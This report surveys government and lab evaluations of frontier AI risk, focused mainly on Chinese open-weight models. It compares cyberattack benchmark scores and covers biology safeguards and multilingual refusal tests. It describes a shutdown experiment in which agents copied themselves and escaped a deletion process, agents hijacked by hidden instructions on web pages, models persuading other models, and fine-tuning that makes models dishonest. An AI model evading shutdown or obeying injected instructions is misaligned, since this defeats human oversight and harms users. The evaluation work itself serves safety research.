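| Persuasion and manipulation | Most above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most may be above the yellow line |
| Collusion between AI agents | No rating |

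The biological and chemical result is the most worrying and the least certain. The laboratory tested whether models could find mistakes in written laboratory procedures, what they knew about hazardous substances, and whether they refused inappropriate requests. It couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, but said it would need to study in more detail how an attacker might use them. Written tests also can't measure practical skill.

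The laboratory chose the tests and doesn't work for the companies whose models it tested, so its results are more independent than a developer's own. But it is state-backed and also develops models, none of which were among the 18 it tested. It tested models that were already available, so its results came too late to affect their initial release.

### The 2026 edition

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's assessment in February 2026. It covers 13 newer models, including eight from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu AI. The project's website, AI45Lab, still listed this edition as current in April.

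The new edition updates five risk areas but not biological and chemical risks. Its overview table also no longer gives a zone for each risk, so readers can't easily tell whether the newer models have moved closer to a red line. Liu and colleagues conclude that current risks are manageable but need continuous monitoring.

The cyber test has 32 practice environments. In 17 of them, the model attacks one computer with a known flaw. Seven involve several computers, some of which may have no flaw, and five require the model to use one computer to reach the next. The other three protect the target with a firewall. The overall score is a weighted average of the four results:

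score = 0.2 × single computer + 0.3 × several computers + 0.3 × chained attack + 0.2 × firewall

For Alibaba's Qwen3-max, this gives 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.19, where 1 means complete success. The table shows eight of the ten models tested.

| Model | Single computer | Several computers | Chained attack | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
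| GPT-5.2 (US) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max (China) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 (China) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (China) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (US) | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (China) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Kimi K2 (China) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

The best Chinese model beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro but scored just over half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model completed the hardest chained attack, which ran across two connected networks.

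The scores are only a rough guide because the table doesn't match the text. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives three models a score of 0.333, or one success in three. If the text is right, MiniMax-M2.1's overall score would fall from 0.153 to about 0.09. A score of 0.067 on the chained attacks is also odd, since one success in five pass-or-fail tasks would give 0.2. The testers may have given partial credit.

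Liu and colleagues also tested 21 versions of models from 2025 or earlier to see whether AI agents would copy themselves to avoid being shut down. Each agent ran an online service while an automatic process kept removing copies of it. Making more copies in the same place didn't help for long, so to escape, the agent had to set up a separate service that the process didn't target.

DeepSeek-V3 made a copy in 90% of runs and escaped in 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of runs without its extended reasoning mode. Only one of the Alibaba versions escaped, in 10% of runs.

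These results are less alarming than they sound. The agent had instructions to keep its service available and take "appropriate measures" if copies disappeared, and it had the controls for making new ones, so setting up a backup was arguably part of its job. The test shows that some models can work out how to get round a shutdown process, but not that they would do so against instructions or could steal their own weights from a guarded computer.

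The persuasion results also need careful interpretation, because people may be harder to persuade than AI models. In one experiment, ten models tried to influence how another AI model voted. ByteDance's Doubao succeeded 94.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 65.3%. Liu and colleagues found that AI models are easy to persuade, partly because developers train them to please users.

Liu and colleagues found that a model can become dishonest on unrelated subjects if only 1–5% of the data used to train it further is bad. A company that adapts a Chinese open-weight model could therefore make it less honest by accident.

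Researchers also tested whether web pages with hidden instructions could hijack AI agents. The attacks worked against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 53% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 23% and MiniMax-M2.1 in 3%. The percentages suggest that each model faced only about 30 cases, so the exact figures could easily change. But the difference between Qwen3-32B and MiniMax-M2.1 is too large to be mostly chance, so Chinese models evidently vary too much in security to be judged as a group.

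### Other tests in China

Concordia AI also tracks frontier risks in models from 15 developers in China and abroad. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* covers the third quarter of 2025. It scores each model separately for capability and safety, and uses a risk index to track overall danger. Over the previous year, the highest recorded risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

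The cyber, biological and chemical risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. A falling index doesn't necessarily mean a developer's models have become less capable of harm, since better refusal of harmful requests could also lower the index. The capability score is a better guide to the risk from open-weight models.

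Concordia AI found that four models did better than human experts at correcting biological laboratory procedures. It named only one of them, o4-mini, which is American. Safeguards were generally weak. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time.

In July 2026, Concordia AI launched a second version of its monitoring platform. According to the headline in *AI Safety in China*, multiple models had crossed a key threshold, so the 2025 results may understate the current risk.

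*AI Safety in China* also reports that the think tank CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in 2025 and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. In 9.5% of cases, the attack code that non-experts got from the models could do real harm without any changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

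Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT anonymised most of its results. Anonymity may persuade companies to cooperate, but it also prevents customers from using the results to avoid the riskiest models and spares the developers of those models embarrassment.

### American and British tests

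In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, security, cost and adoption, the last two of which have little to do with safety.

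Politics can also delay results. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated, and by then anyone who wanted the model could have downloaded it.

CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and again found that a Chinese model trailed leading American ones on cyber tasks. It also found the model heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Since the model's political censorship varies with the user's language, its safeguards against dangerous requests might too.

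UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because either might be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. It then looked for older closed models with similar results and compared the release dates.

The main test had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to eight that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

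UK AISI also had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network ten times. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models for cyberattacks even when it came out. V4-Pro therefore seems to be more than seven months behind on long attacks. That is closer to CAISI's general estimate of eight months for the model, so the range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

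The new estimate is shorter than the gap of six to ten months that UK AISI measured in 2025, so defenders now have less time to prepare. But it doesn't show how soon an open-weight model will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026.

The Chinese models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts can make up for a model's unreliability, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

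UK AISI's tests probably provide the best available evidence on cyberattacks. It used its own tasks and didn't need the developers' permission, since the models' weights were public. Safeguards rarely hindered the testers. They made no special effort to draw out the Chinese models' full abilities, so they think they slightly underestimated the models. They also warn against drawing conclusions about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

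### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used the same simulated company network and a test called ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average score of the leading American models on ExploitBench.

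| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for them, but far behind the leading models. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

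Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models succeeded six or seven times out of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even at a 10% rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one used in the tests, which had no defenders, set off no alarms and contained a deliberate route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying in the tests.

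Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out was an improvement on the delay over DeepSeek-R1, but it came only four days before Moonshot's deadline. The published assessment contained no request for Moonshot to wait and no threshold for stopping the release, and Moonshot released the weights. A more alarming score might have led to political pressure, but neither institute could have ordered a Chinese company to hold its model back. The assessment also covered only cyberattacks, not biological or chemical risks.

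### South Korea and the joint tests

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has taken part in joint tests with the international network of institutes. In a 2025 exercise, the institutes tested two foreign open-weight models in ten languages, including Korean. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy, and also checked how well the safeguards resisted attempts to bypass them. The exercise mainly tested whether the models refused requests. It helps show whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Korean, but it doesn't measure how well a model can plan an attack.

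In another exercise that year, on AI agents, the institutes looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, mainly to improve their testing methods rather than to rank models. Such work is useful because small differences in set-up, such as the number of steps an agent may take, can change the result. But South Korean officials can't determine from it whether a domestic model is safe to release.

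Neither edition of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment included a South Korean model. Testing would be most useful for the science ministry's planned cybersecurity model, which could be much better at attacks than expected for its size. The institute could test it on a simulated network like the British one before deciding who may use it.

### The UAE and Brazil

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's two lists don't include any Emirati or Brazilian models either. UK AISI chose open-weight models that might be the best at cyberattacks, so Falcon and Maritaca's Portuguese-language models would be unlikely candidates. They are less likely than the strongest Chinese models to have dangerous abilities, but their absence from these tests isn't evidence that they are safe.

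Tests of a related model can sometimes help in assessing a new one, but further training can evidently change the results a lot. K2 Think, a reasoning model from G42 and an Abu Dhabi university, builds on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested two models of the same size from that family. In the shutdown experiment, the ordinary version copied itself in 10% of runs, while QwQ-32b, which Alibaba had trained further to reason, did so in 40%, though neither escaped. G42 therefore can't rely on tests of Alibaba's models to judge its own.

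Brazil could get useful evidence fairly cheaply by testing whether chatbots refuse harmful requests in Portuguese, which was not one of the ten languages in the joint exercise. Brazilian testers could translate an existing set of requests and run it on the chatbots that Brazilians already use. They would have less need to repeat the expensive tests of cyber capability, because a model that can break into a network for a user writing in English can probably do the same for one writing in Portuguese.
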